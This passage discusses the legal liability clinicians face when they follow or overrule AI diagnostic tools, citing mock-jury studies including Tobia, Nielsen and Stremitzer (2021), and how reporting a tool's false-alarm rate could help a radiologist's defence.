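Regulations determine what manufacturers and hospitals must do, but a clinician deciding whether to overrule a tool may think first about being sued. In a mock-jury experiment that Brown University described, a radiologist who missed an abnormality had a weaker defence if the AI had found it, but fared about as well as with no AI if the AI had missed it too.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. If the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. If it had recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the doctor.

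These results suggest that overruling a tool is often legally riskier than agreeing with it, which gives clinicians a reason to agree even when they doubt it. This incentive motivates the defensive follow-up described earlier, and it could raise a hospital's agreement rate without improving diagnosis. The evidence is limited because participants read short written cases and did not deliberate as a jury would.

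In some versions of the radiology case, participants reached more lenient verdicts when they learned how often the AI was wrong. A hospital that had measured its tool's false alarm rate could report that rate to a court, and the radiologist could explain that dismissing a flag is usually the right decision.
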